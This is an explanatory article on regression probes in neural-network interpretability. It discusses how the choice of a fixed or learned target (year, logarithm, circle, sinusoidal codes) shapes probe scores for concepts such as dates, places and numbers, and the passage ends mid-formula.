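# Fixed and learned targets in regression probes: bias, collapse, overfitting and identifiability

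## Regression probes, targets and continuous concepts

A regression probe is a small statistical model that predicts a number from the internal activity of a neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these probes to test whether a network encodes a continuous concept, such as a date, a place or the size of a number. If a simple probe can recover the date from the network's internal activity, then that activity carries information about dates in an accessible form. The result of the test depends on which number researchers choose as the probe's target. For example, they can represent a date as a year, a logarithm or a decade.

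The string "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" does not contain the song's release year, 1975. A language model such as Llama 2, an open-weights model from Meta, splits the string into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network computes a result from these lists and adds it back to them. The running total is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are that token's activations. The smallest Llama 2 has 4,096 activations per token at each of its 32 layers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the titles and creators of 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 through the model, saved the activations at the last token of each, and tried to recover the release dates from them with a linear formula.

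Probing is older than large language models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and trained them separately, so that training the probes did not change the network. Their probes predicted the image classes, but they noted that probes could be fit to any other labels.

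Probes are kept linear so that they measure how easily information can be read from a layer, rather than whether it is there. A layer can't add information about its input, so a sufficiently powerful decoder would do best on the raw pixels. But Alain and Bengio found that the validation error of linear probes on ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured.

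### The probe and its score

Write x for the vector of activations. A linear probe predicts

ŷ = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per activation, w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products, and b is a constant, the intercept. Geometrically, w picks out a direction in activation space, and the prediction depends only on how far along that direction x lies. Least squares chooses the w and b that make the total squared error as small as possible over the examples i = 1, …, n:

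minimise Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)²

With 4,096 weights to adjust, the fit can pick up chance patterns in the sample. When there are at least as many weights as examples, a linear formula can usually reproduce any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from an overfitted probe would be meaningless. The usual remedy is the ridge penalty, which adds λ‖w‖² to the sum above, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ shrinks the weights, most of all along directions in which the activations barely vary.

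In the definition that *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives, the penalty applies to w and leaves b alone. That detail matters for dates. All the release years lie between 1950 and 2020, and a penalty on b would drag the predictions towards the year zero. To set λ, Gurnee and Tegmark used leave-one-out cross-validation: fit on all the training examples except one, predict that one, repeat for each example, and keep the λ with the smallest error. (For ridge regression an algebraic shortcut gives the same answer without thousands of refits.)

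The score comes from held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in the fitting. Its usual form is

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

with ȳ the mean of the target. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the mean every time gives 0. Held-out scores have no lower limit, because a probe that extrapolates badly can do far worse than the mean. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes robot-control models for the positions of objects, met strongly negative values and reported them all as −1. For the release dates, the smallest Llama 2 reached about 0.79. The typical error was therefore a bit under half the spread of the dates themselves, since √(1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.46.

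Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a score of 0.79 means little without a floor, the score that some simpler description of the input already achieves. To find one, he fitted decoders to the spelling of the names alone, without a language model. Llama 2 scored an R² of 0.79 both for the songs, films and books and for the death years of historical figures. Spelling alone gave 0.16 for the former and 0.60 for the latter, so the model exceeded the floor by 0.63 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

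Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Averaged over the words in a name, these vectors predicted year of death with an R² between 0.42 and 0.57, so a good part of what a probe finds may be simple word association. Even a score far above any baseline shows only that the date can be decoded. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model does not necessarily use what a probe can read.

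### One concept, many targets

So far we have taken the target y as given. Separating the concept from the numbers that describe it helps show what we assumed in doing so.

The concept space Z is the set of values the concept can take. For release dates it is a line segment from 1950 to 2020; for weekdays it is a circle, since Monday follows Sunday; for places it is a plane or the surface of a globe. A feature is a function f that assigns a real number to each value z in Z. A feature map combines several features to assign a vector to each z. The target y = f(z) is the feature the probe has to predict.

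The literature uses the word "feature" inconsistently. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses it for the whole concept, while *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses it for a function of the concept's value. The question of targets is hard to state without the second usage.

The question "Does the model encode time?" is about Z, but a regression also needs a function f of Z to predict. For time, f could be the year itself, the logarithm of the years elapsed since the release, or an indicator that equals 1 for the ten years of the 1980s and 0 for all others. A full set of such indicators, one per decade, makes a feature map for decades. Each choice of f defines a different regression problem on the same dates.

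The first two targets put the dates in the same order, apart from a reversal, but space them differently. Modell and colleagues used log(2019 − year) for the years of the twentieth century. On that scale, the step from 1900 to 1910 has length 0.09, while the step from 1989 to 1999 has length 0.41. Squared error therefore penalizes confusing 1989 with 1999 about twenty times as heavily as confusing 1900 with 1910, whereas it penalizes both mistakes equally when the target is the plain year.

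In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the activations for the years 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in nearly chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between year and position. But recent years were further apart than earlier ones, which does not fit a plain timeline, so the researchers tried a logarithmic scale. Distances along the curve matched that scale with a correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence that the plain year was the wrong scale for that model. It is weaker evidence for the logarithm in particular, because the researchers tried it after the plain year had failed, and they set the zero point at 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year.

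Researchers often pick a target for more mundane reasons. In one of his experiments, where small networks had to combine the results of simulated studies, Garg probed for the logarithm of a quantity because the raw values were badly skewed (a skewness of 3.9, against −0.6 after the logarithm). This choice is statistically sensible, but it is based on the distribution of the data, and the network may represent the quantity on another scale. The ​candidates also include shapes other than a line. For expressions of time in text, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, list lines, logarithmic lines, semicircles, circles and unordered clusters as rival hypotheses.

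### The curve inside the activations

Which features a linear probe can recover depends on how the network lays the concept out. A simple model of this, which Modell states in general form, splits each activation vector into two parts:

x = φ(z) + η(ξ)

Here z is the value of the concept and φ(z) is its contribution to the activations. Everything else about the input is ξ, and its contribution, η(ξ), is the nuisance. For "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", z is 1975, and ξ includes the facts that the work is a song, the band is British and the last word is "Rhapsody".

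Superposition is the idea that the representations of separate concepts add together. It allows a network to hold more concepts than it has dimensions if few concepts are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. A toy model in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) places 64 straight segments and 64 curved shapes, each representing a concept, in 128 dimensions. A curved shape needs at least two dimensions, so the 128 concepts would need at least 192 dimensions to avoid overlapping.

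Put the additive model into the probe and the prediction becomes

w·x + b = w·φ(z) + b + w·η(ξ)

The first two terms depend only on the concept, and the last is interference. The interference is small when w is nearly perpendicular to the directions that the nuisance occupies, which is how Modell and colleagues explain why linear probes work at all.

Modell also assumes that z and ξ are statistically independent, so the nuisance behaves like noise with the same average at every date. This is doubtful for songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark mention that the different kinds of work are not spread evenly over the years, so the kind of work, which is part of ξ, carries some information about z. The average activation for titles from 1955 then contains φ(1955) plus whatever is typical of the works that dominate that year in the dataset, and the pairs of activations and dates alone are not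 enough to separate the two.

As z runs through the concept space, φ(z) traces a shape in activation space called the representation manifold. If the concept space is closed and bounded, and φ is continuous and never sends two values to the same point, then the manifold has the same topology as the concept space. A segment of time becomes a curve with two ends, and the circle of weekdays becomes a loop. Topology doesn't determine the manifold's exact shape. The time curve may be straight, or it may twist through many dimensions while remaining one-dimensional, like a coiled wire.

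A network might bend a timeline because a curve lets linear probes read out more functions of the year. If the timeline is straight, with φ(z) = z·u for some fixed vector u, every linear probe yields (w·u)z + b, a straight-line function of the year. No choice of w picks out the 1980s, because a straight-line function cannot be high in the middle and low at both ends. If the timeline instead bends into a second direction, with φ(z) = z·u₁ + z²·u₂ and u₁ and u₂ linearly independent, linear probes can produce any parabola in z, including one that peaks around 1985. Each further dimension adds another function that probes can combine with these.

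Modell and colleagues work this out for polynomials. To make every polynomial up to degree p readable by a linear projection, with all representations scaled to length one, they use p + 2 dimensions, so cubic functions of one variable take five. Since each layer of a network begins largely with linear operations on the previous one, they propose as a working hypothesis that networks bend their manifolds to make more functions of the concept available to the next layer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) credits Karkada and colleagues with another account, which traces such curves to symmetries in the statistics of language. If that account is right, a bend need not serve any later computation.

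Whatever the cause of this geometry, a high R² for the year shows only that the curve advances steadily with time along one direction. The probe does not measure the curve's shape in the remaining dimensions, which could be almost anything.

### Choosing the target or fitting it

A researcher can respond to this in two ways. One is to fix the target: choose f beforehand, then fit only w and b. This is ordinary regression, and it is what Gurnee and Tegmark did with the release date. The other is to learn the target, which means minimising

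Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²

over f as well as over w and b, so that the data determine which function of time the activations encode most accurately. Modell's Manifold Probe works this way.

The difficulty with a fixed target is bias. If the R² for the year is low, the network may hold little information about dates, or it may hold plenty on a scale that no linear formula converts into years. A high R² is also ambiguous, because the probe learns the conversion into calendar years from the researcher's labels.

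Learning the target removes that particular commitment but allows degenerate fits. In the sum above, setting f(z) = 0 for every date, w = 0 and b = 0 gives zero error, although the probe has found nothing. Some constraint has to exclude this solution, as well as less obvious ones in which f keeps only a trivial part of the concept or overfits individual data points.

Identifiability remains a problem even when the constraints work as intended and data are unlimited, because several different answers may fit equally well. In the simplest case, changing the signs of f, w and b together leaves every squared error unchanged, so the data cannot determine whether the learned time scale should run forwards or backwards.

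## How a fixed target biases the result

Besides release dates, Gurnee and Tegmark used several other fixed targets: the latitude and longitude of places, the death years of historical figures and the publication dates of headlines. In addition to the songs, films and books, they collected 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, as well as 37,539 historical figures and 28,389 New York Times headlines. They put all of a creator's works in either the training data or the test data, because a probe could otherwise score well by memorising each creator's decade. They then fitted a ridge probe at every layer of three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

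The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. To find out whether the linear formula was holding the scores back, Gurnee and Tegmark also trained a nonlinear probe on the same targets, a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with 256 hidden units. The held-out R² values at 60% of the models' depth were:

| Dataset | 7B, linear | 7B, MLP | 70B, linear | 70B, MLP |
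|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" takes the small gaps between the linear and MLP probes' scores as strong evidence that Llama 2 represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear formula can decode them. Outside New York, the table supports the weaker claim well. The stronger claim is about the scale on which the model stores a place or a date, but calendar years and degrees of latitude are human conventions that the researchers supplied.

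### Two examples without noise

Two small examples show how much the choice of scale can matter. In both, the activations determine the concept exactly, nothing else interferes and the data are unlimited, so any score below 1 comes from the target.

Suppose a network stores an angle z as the two activations cos z and sin z, and that all angles between −π and π are equally likely. A linear probe for z can only produce w₁ cos z + w₂ sin z + b. The cosine is no help, because it takes the same value at z and −z, so its covariance with z is zero. For the sine,

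Cov(z, sin z) = (1/2π) ∫ z sin z dz = 1, with the integral running from −π to π

Var(sin z) = 1/2 and Var(z) = π²/3

The best slope is the covariance divided by Var(sin z), which gives the prediction 2 sin z. Its R² is the squared correlation:

R² = 1² / (1/2 · π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

The same two activations predict sin z and cos z with an R² of 1. The raw angle scores badly mainly because its labels jump from π to −π. Just below π, the probe predicts almost 0, an error of about π. Just past the jump, the activations have barely changed, but the probe makes the same error in the other direction.

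Now let the network also store cos 2z and sin 2z, then cos 3z and sin 3z, and so on up to K. Each new pair explains a further share of the variance of z, and the score becomes

R² = (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/K²)

Suppose a layer encodes an angle θ, uniformly distributed between −π and π, as cos kθ and sin kθ for k = 1 to K. A linear probe trained to predict θ itself can reach an R² of at most (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + ... + 1/K²), which is 0.61 for K = 1, 0.76 for K = 2, 0.83 for K = 3 and 0.94 for K = 10. A researcher who saw the score rise from 0.61 to 0.83 between two layers might conclude that the later layer encodes the angle more precisely, when both encode it exactly.

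The second example has no circle in it. The network stores log z, and z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and M. Write u = z/M, which shifts the stored logarithm by a constant and rescales the target, so R² does not change. Then

Cov(u, log u) = E[u log u] − E[u]·E[log u] = −1/4 + 1/2 = 1/4

Var(u) = 1/12 and Var(log u) = 1

R² = (1/4)² / (1/12) = 0.75

If a network stores log z and z is uniform between 0 and M, the best linear prediction of z is M(3/4 + (1/4) log(z/M)). This prediction never exceeds three quarters of M, and it is negative for the smallest 5% of values. Its squared correlation with z is 0.75. Squared correlation is symmetric, so a linear probe for log z would also score 0.75 if the network stored z itself. If the values lie only between M/2 and M, the logarithm is nearly linear and the score for z rises to 0.99.

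In the logarithm example, the probe still orders every pair of values correctly, so the rank correlation between prediction and truth is exactly 1, while R² is 0.75. Gurnee and Tegmark found a similar gap in Llama 2. They fitted probes to the activations' leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, adding components step by step. The rank correlation rose much faster than R². Their explanation is that the leading directions already carry the order of places and dates, and that the probe needs the extra parameters to convert the model's coordinates into degrees and timestamps.

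### What a high score leaves out

High scores can also mislead. For example, a network might place the number z on a helix, with the three activations z, cos(2πz/10) and sin(2πz/10). A probe for z gets an R² of 1 from the first activation alone. If training removed the cosine and sine activations, which make the last digit easy to read off, the score would not change.

Modell found extra structure of this sort in the data on release dates. When he used the Manifold Probe to learn a function of time from Llama 2 7B, the most predictable function was almost exactly the calendar year, so Gurnee and Tegmark had picked a good scale for this dataset. But the activations also encoded other functions of the date. After he rotated the five most predictable functions to make each as close to zero as possible over most of the timeline, they picked out decades, with modest held-out R² values between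 0.34 and 0.44. A probe for the year would have missed these functions completely. For places in the United States, the best learned function scored higher than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions singled out individual states.

States raise another problem with the high scores for coordinates. Imagine a model that has no map at all, only a separate yes-or-no direction for each country. A probe can then predict latitude by adding up

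latitude ≈ Σ (latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

with the sum running over all countries. It would put every place at the centre of its country and score well, although the only geography involved came from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility themselves and tested it by leaving out whole countries during training. They measured the proximity error, which is the fraction of places whose predictions land closer to the true location than the prediction for the place in question; random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model it rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a country was missing from the training data. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position.

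Country membership alone would not explain that result, because the probe would have no information about a country it had never seen. But Gurnee and Tegmark counted it as only weak evidence for a real map, because the model might use a hierarchy of regions that cross borders. For release dates, omitting a decade had a much smaller effect (0.105 to 0.122), which fits Modell's finding that the year itself is readable.

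### Numbers as a test case

Researchers disagree most sharply about targets when they probe for numbers. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition questions, with 1,000 for each number length from two to ten digits. Because the numbers spanned nine orders of magnitude, they trained their ridge probes to predict the base-2 logarithm. They chose the logarithm for numerical stability and did not present it as a hypothesis about the network.

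At every layer, the probes had a very high R², but fewer than half of their predictions were within 1% of the true number. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If numbers of each length are evenly spread, the number of digits alone accounts for 99% of the variance of the logarithm, so a probe could reach an R² of 0.99 without any information about which digits they are. In the first layer, the predictions did fall on horizontal lines, with numbers of the same length receiving similar predictions. A probe with normally distributed errors would need an R² above 0.99999 to get half of its predictions within 1%.

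Zhu and colleagues called the encoding linear, or nearly so, because MLP probes showed no clear advantage. They left open whether the model lacked the missing precision or encoded it nonlinearly. One of their experiments on Mistral 7B suggests that the model adds with something other than the overall magnitude. In the question 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the digit 6 with the one from a run in which the first number was 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, as if the first number had become 5978. Replacing the activation at any other digit also changed the answer according to that digit's place value.

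Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, made the target itself the object of comparison. They used models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which give every integer from 0 to 999 its own token, and probed the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. One probe predicted n as a·x + b. A log-linear probe used exp(a·x + b) − 1. The other two gave each candidate number a score,

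score(n) = (W_out sₙ)·(W_in x)

and chose the n with the highest. In this formula sₙ is a fixed code for n, while the matrices W_out and W_in come from the fit. The code was a list of sines and cosines of n for the sinusoidal probe and the binary digits of n for the binary probe. Since a formula supplies sₙ for every n, the probe can recognise numbers that it never met in training. The researchers tested this with 20-fold cross-validation, holding out a twentieth of the numbers at a time.

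The sinusoidal probe recovered the held-out integers almost perfectly in nearly every model and did better than the other probes. The comparison with the linear probe is less fair than it looks, because a regression's prediction counts as correct only if it falls within 0.5 of the right integer on a scale of a thousand. Achieving that half the time takes an R² above 0.99999, so the linear probe can fit very well and still have low accuracy. The binary probe is a better comparison because it has the same form as the sinusoidal probe and differs only in how it encodes the integers.

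Kadlčík and colleagues present their result as contradicting the claim that models encode numbers linearly, but both teams' probes are linear in the activations up to the final step of picking the highest score. The teams disagree about whether f, the readable function of n, is the logarithm of n or a set of waves. One team probed single-token embeddings and the other probed later layers processing long numbers, so both could be right.

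OLMo 2 32B was the exception, because its embeddings show little wave pattern and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A researcher who had tested only this model with only this target could have concluded that the model represents numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that their probe requires prior knowledge of the structure and does not apply to this model.

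For single digits, the obvious fixed target is a circle. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, add three-digit numbers, and probed for the first digit of its answer. A linear regression rounded to the nearest integer did poorly at every layer. They also trained a circular probe, which reads two linear projections and converts the angle they form into a digit. It reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers, as did an MLP and a classifier with a separate direction for each digit.

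The wrong target can fail badly even in an idealised case. Suppose the digits 0 to 9 are placed at equal steps around a circle, without noise, and a linear regression is fitted to the digit. The R² is 0.63, but the probe predicts 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and 5.5 for both 5 and 9. After rounding, it gets at most two of the ten digits right. However, a circle may not fully describe how Gemma represents digits. When Sun and colleagues moved from bare sums to worked solutions of word problems, the circular probe levelled off at around 85% while the MLP and the classifier stayed near 92%.

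Engels and colleagues reported circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of directions, and looked for groups of related directions, so their search did not start from a circular target. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, later fitted a sinusoidal probe to the same concepts. They left out one item at a time, and the probe typically identified six of the seven days and 11 of the 12 months. The item it got wrong was always the first on the list.

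Štefánik and colleagues fixed the target only partly, and their probe learned the frequency, height and starting point of each wave from the data. On numbers in ordinary sentences, sinusoidal probes exceeded 90% accuracy in most of the layers and models tested. The word "universal" in the paper's title needs qualifying, because the study excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B.

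Whether a cyclic target works can also depend on a model's architecture and training. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens and used linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by T, which for T = 10 is its last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification. On the last digit, a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, scored 85. An LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, stayed at chance, even though its embeddings had a stronger periodic component at T = 10 than the Transformer's. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, raised the LSTM's score to 39. The Transformer scored 85 when trained with the Muon optimizer, but 72 with the more common AdamW.

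How can an embedding repeat every ten numbers without revealing the last digit? Fu and colleagues constructed embeddings of the form

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of whole multiples of T in n. With A = 1 and B = T = 10 this is simply e(n) = n, the ordinary number line. It has a periodic component at T = 10, because numbers ending in 9 are on average larger than numbers ending in 0. But a linear classifier can only cut the line into at most ten intervals, and any long interval contains all the last digits about equally often. For the numbers 0 to 999 it gets no more than 10.9% right, whereas a linear probe for n itself would score a perfect 1.

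The same team also trained networks only on addition. Probes for the last digit were almost perfect with nine-digit sums but stayed near chance with three-digit sums, in which every number is a single token. A target that suits one model may therefore fail on another that performs a similar task.

### Making the probe nonlinear

Using a more flexible probe can make the choice of target matter less. If no two values of the concept produce the same activations, then z is a function of x, and so is f(z) for every f. In the examples without noise, a flexible probe could apply an exponential to undo the logarithm, or compute the angle from its sine and cosine, and every target would score close to 1. With noise, the scores still depend somewhat on f, because squared error is measured on the scale of the target.

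A nonlinear probe's score no longer measures what a later layer could read out with a single linear operation, which is why Alain and Bengio kept their probes linear. On the number line above, a nonlinear probe could find the last digit by learning to divide by ten, so its accuracy would reflect the probe's computation rather than the model's. Sun and colleagues worried about this for sums, since a probe that can read both operands might do the addition itself. They found that MLP probes could already read the operands' digits at layer 5, with accuracies from 88% to 100%, but that probes for the result became accurate only in much later layers. The probes are therefore unlikely to have done the addition themselves, at least with the few hundred training examples available.

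MLP probes have a more modest use as a check on linear probes. For the raw angle, an MLP would score near 1 against the linear probe's 0.61, and the gap would show that the scale was wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark compare the two probes for this reason, but in practice the check is not very sensitive. A network with 256 hidden units can reproduce any linear formula, so with unlimited data its best fit could never be worse than a linear probe's. Yet on the headlines in the 7B model, the MLP scored 0.467 against the linear probe's 0.564. It must have lost at least 0.097 to overfitting or poor training, and a loss of that size could hide a real benefit from curvature. The 70B results are more convincing, since the two probes score within about 0.015 of each other on every dataset except New York. But a small gap shows only that a linear probe can read the chosen target about as well as the MLP can.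 Other functions of the concept could be just as readable.

The circular and log-linear probes apply a known function after a linear readout. The log-linear probe, exp(a·x + b) − 1, is a linear readout of log(n + 1) in another form, and the circular probe is a linear readout of a sine and a cosine. The researcher can therefore still claim linear access, but still has to choose the function in advance.

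### Reasons to fix the target anyway

Fixing the target in advance makes it a hypothesis that can fail, and the failure is informative if the hypothesis was serious. Because Kadlčík and colleagues committed to sine waves, OLMo 2 32B stood out as different from its relatives. A probe with a learned target might have found some readable function in every model and hidden the difference. The logarithm that Zhu and colleagues used for numerical convenience was a less informative test, since nobody had predicted that a network would use it.

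Fixed targets also allow comparisons between models. The R² for release dates was 0.788 in the 7B model, 0.806 in the 13B model and 0.885 in the 70B model, and all three scores refer to the same calendar years. If each model had its own learned function of time, the scores would refer to three different quantities. The comparison is still narrow, because a rising score can reflect either more precise information or a change of scale, as it does for the angle with added harmonics.

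Sometimes the user needs the probe to predict a particular number anyway. Sun and colleagues trained one probe to predict the digit a model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit, then flagged an error whenever the two disagreed. Most of the detectors they built with this and similar designs were more than 90% accurate. The two outputs can be compared only if both probes use the same scale.

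A fixed target is simple to test against chance. Researchers can shuffle the labels, refit the probe and measure its score when the labels no longer match the inputs. Kadlčík and colleagues did this by permuting the embeddings, and also by replacing them with random vectors. Accuracy was zero in both cases. With a learned target, researchers also have to repeat the search for f in every shuffled run, because a search over many functions can find one that fits even random labels.

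## Comparing several fixed targets, or cutting the concept into bins

A researcher who doubts any single target can fit a probe to each of several candidates and compare the probes on held-out data. Tiblias and colleagues built Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling (SMDS) for this purpose. The user specifies how far apart each pair of concept values should be, and SMDS computes targets from those distances. On a line, 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as two dates in a year can be, while on a circle they are neighbours. Each choice of distance is a hypothesis about the shape the dates form in the network.

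### From distances to targets

Write yᵢ for the label of example i, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and d(yᵢ, yⱼ) for the distance that the hypothesis assigns to two labels. SMDS looks for a matrix W that projects the activations into a few dimensions so that the projected points lie at the right distances from each other. Its loss is

L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

with the sum running over all pairs of examples. Minimising this directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues approximate the solution in two steps. Classical multi-dimensional scaling, an old technique for turning a table of distances into a map, gives every label a set of coordinates. A ridge regression with a fixed penalty of 0.1 then predicts those coordinates from the activations. The second step is an ordinary linear probe with several targets at once, so SMDS amounts to generating fixed feature maps and comparing them.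 For a circle the coordinates are cos 2πy and sin 2πy, which resemble the targets of the sinusoidal probe for numbers.

The team tried seven distances based on shapes that earlier studies had reported. In the table, δ is the absolute difference between two labels and M is the largest label.

| Shape | Distance | Equivalent targets |
|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | y |
| Logarithmic line | difference between log yᵢ and log yⱼ | log y |
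| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | cos πy, sin πy |
| Logarithmic semicircle | as for the semicircle, with log y in place of y | cos(π log y), sin(π log y) |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | cos 2πy, sin 2πy |
| Discrete circle | min(δ, M + 1 − δ) | nearly those of the circle |
| Clusters | 0 for equal labels, otherwise 1 | one corner of a solid per label |

Tiblias and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions at three, which puts the cluster hypothesis at a disadvantage. In three dimensions, at most four points can all be the same distance from each other, so clusters can fit the four seasons but not 365 separate dates.

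The score for each shape is its stress on held-out examples:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

The paper reports −log S, so higher is better. For a circle, a score near 1 means that the probe has found nothing, because even a useless projection gets some distances about right by luck. Points scattered at random around a circle of the right size would have S = 2 − 16/π² ≈ 0.38, which is a score of 0.97. When the researchers shuffled the labels of calendar dates, the circle scored 0.995 on Llama-3.2-3B.

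### Which shapes won

Each prompt describes three people doing something at different times and then asks, for example, which of them was first. Five datasets cover calendar dates, times of day, durations, frequencies ("every 3 days") and births on the day of a twentieth-century event. Three variants keep the sentences about dates or times but ask who was born in spring, say, or who goes for a walk in the morning. The main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2 2B. The team also examined their base versions and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They fitted every shape at every layer, using 500 correctly answered prompts for each combination of model and task.

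These scores are for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B at the last token of the prompt. The shuffled scores come from a separate cross-validation run.

| Concept | Best shape | Its score | Plain line | Best shape, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Circle | 2.268 | 1.854 | 0.995 |
| Season | Clusters | 6.846 | 6.310 | 0.998 |
| Duration | Logarithmic line | 2.943 | 1.866 | 0.513 |
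| Frequency | Logarithmic line | 3.573 | 1.805 | 0.523 |
| Date of a historical event | Semicircle | 1.985 | 1.808 | 0.722 |
| Time of day | Circle | 1.210 | 0.720 | 0.987 |
| Part of the day | Clusters | 6.979 | 6.450 | 0.961 |

The same shapes scored best in the other instruction-tuned models, with few exceptions. The logarithm had the clearest lead, but Tiblias and colleagues caution that the durations and frequencies in their prompts were spaced logarithmically, so the result may be an artefact of the dataset. The circle scored best for the time of day, but its score was barely above that of shuffled labels, so the best-scoring shape can still be a poor fit. The team found a clear circle at the token where the time appears in the sentence, but no well-organised shape at the end of the prompt.

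The shape also depended on the question. The dates formed a circle at the last token when the prompt asked who did something first, but formed clusters when it asked about seasons. A target that fits the activations at one token may therefore not fit them a few words later.

Tiblias and colleagues warn that rival shapes often score almost equally well. For calendar dates in Llama-3.2-3B, the circle scored 2.268, the discrete circle 2.211 and the semicircle 2.146. To separate the shapes, the team first ran ten-fold cross-validation five times. They then used a Friedman test to check whether the rankings differed by more than chance, and a Nemenyi test to compare the shapes in pairs. On most tasks, the best shape did not differ significantly from those ranked second to fourth. The team next drew 500 bootstrap samples, fitting on each sample and scoring on the examples left out of it. In this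 second analysis, the best shape differed significantly from the rest on every task but one.

That second result is weaker than it sounds, because all 500 bootstrap runs resample the same few hundred activations. Extra runs make the average score more precise for those prompts, but they don't show that new prompts would produce the same ranking.

The exception was whether a date fell in a warm or cold month. With only two labels, every shape reduces to two points, and six of the seven shapes tied exactly. The circle failed completely because its distance formula puts the labels 0 and 1 in the same place.

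Tiblias and colleagues suggest that the scores are so close because models may hold several valid representations of a concept at once. A more mundane reason is that W can pick out whichever directions suit the hypothesis, and a curve that twists through many dimensions has different shapes when projected onto different directions. If the activations trace one turn of a helix, for example, both the line and the circle fit perfectly. The shapes are therefore not mutually exclusive, and the score measures how easily a linear probe can read each one.

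The helix isn't on the list, so it can't win. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests hypotheses and doesn't discover new shapes. They recommend treating the lack of a clear winner as a sign that the list needs new candidates. But the list can be just as incomplete when there is a clear winner, because the winner's score doesn't measure how well an unlisted shape would have done.

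Adding targets to the list is easy, because any distance can be used. For cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map, a cylinder or great-circle distances in all three main models. The sphere's coordinates also have an advantage over latitude and longitude as targets, because they don't jump at the 180th meridian.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the directions that SMDS finds. They added random noise to the first layer's activations at the time expression, restricted to those directions, and measured how often Llama-3.2-3B still answered correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when they disturbed only two dimensions. The same noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect until the subspace had about 100 dimensions. This is good evidence that the model needs the information in these directions. It doesn't favour the circle over the semicircle,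 because the researchers compared these directions only with random ones, and a probe for a rival shape might well have found directions that matter just as much.

### One class per interval

Binning avoids the need to choose a shape for the target, such as linear or logarithmic time, because each date is labeled only with the interval it falls in. The researcher cuts the concept space into intervals and trains a linear classifier with one weight vector per interval. The classifier picks the interval k with the highest score wₖ·x + bₖ.

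The theory of *feature fields* gives the weight vectors a joint interpretation. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, define a feature field as a feature whose value is a whole function over a space, such as a probability distribution over dates, where an ordinary feature is a single number. A linear field probe reads such a function from the activations through

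f(x, z) = x·Ψ(z)

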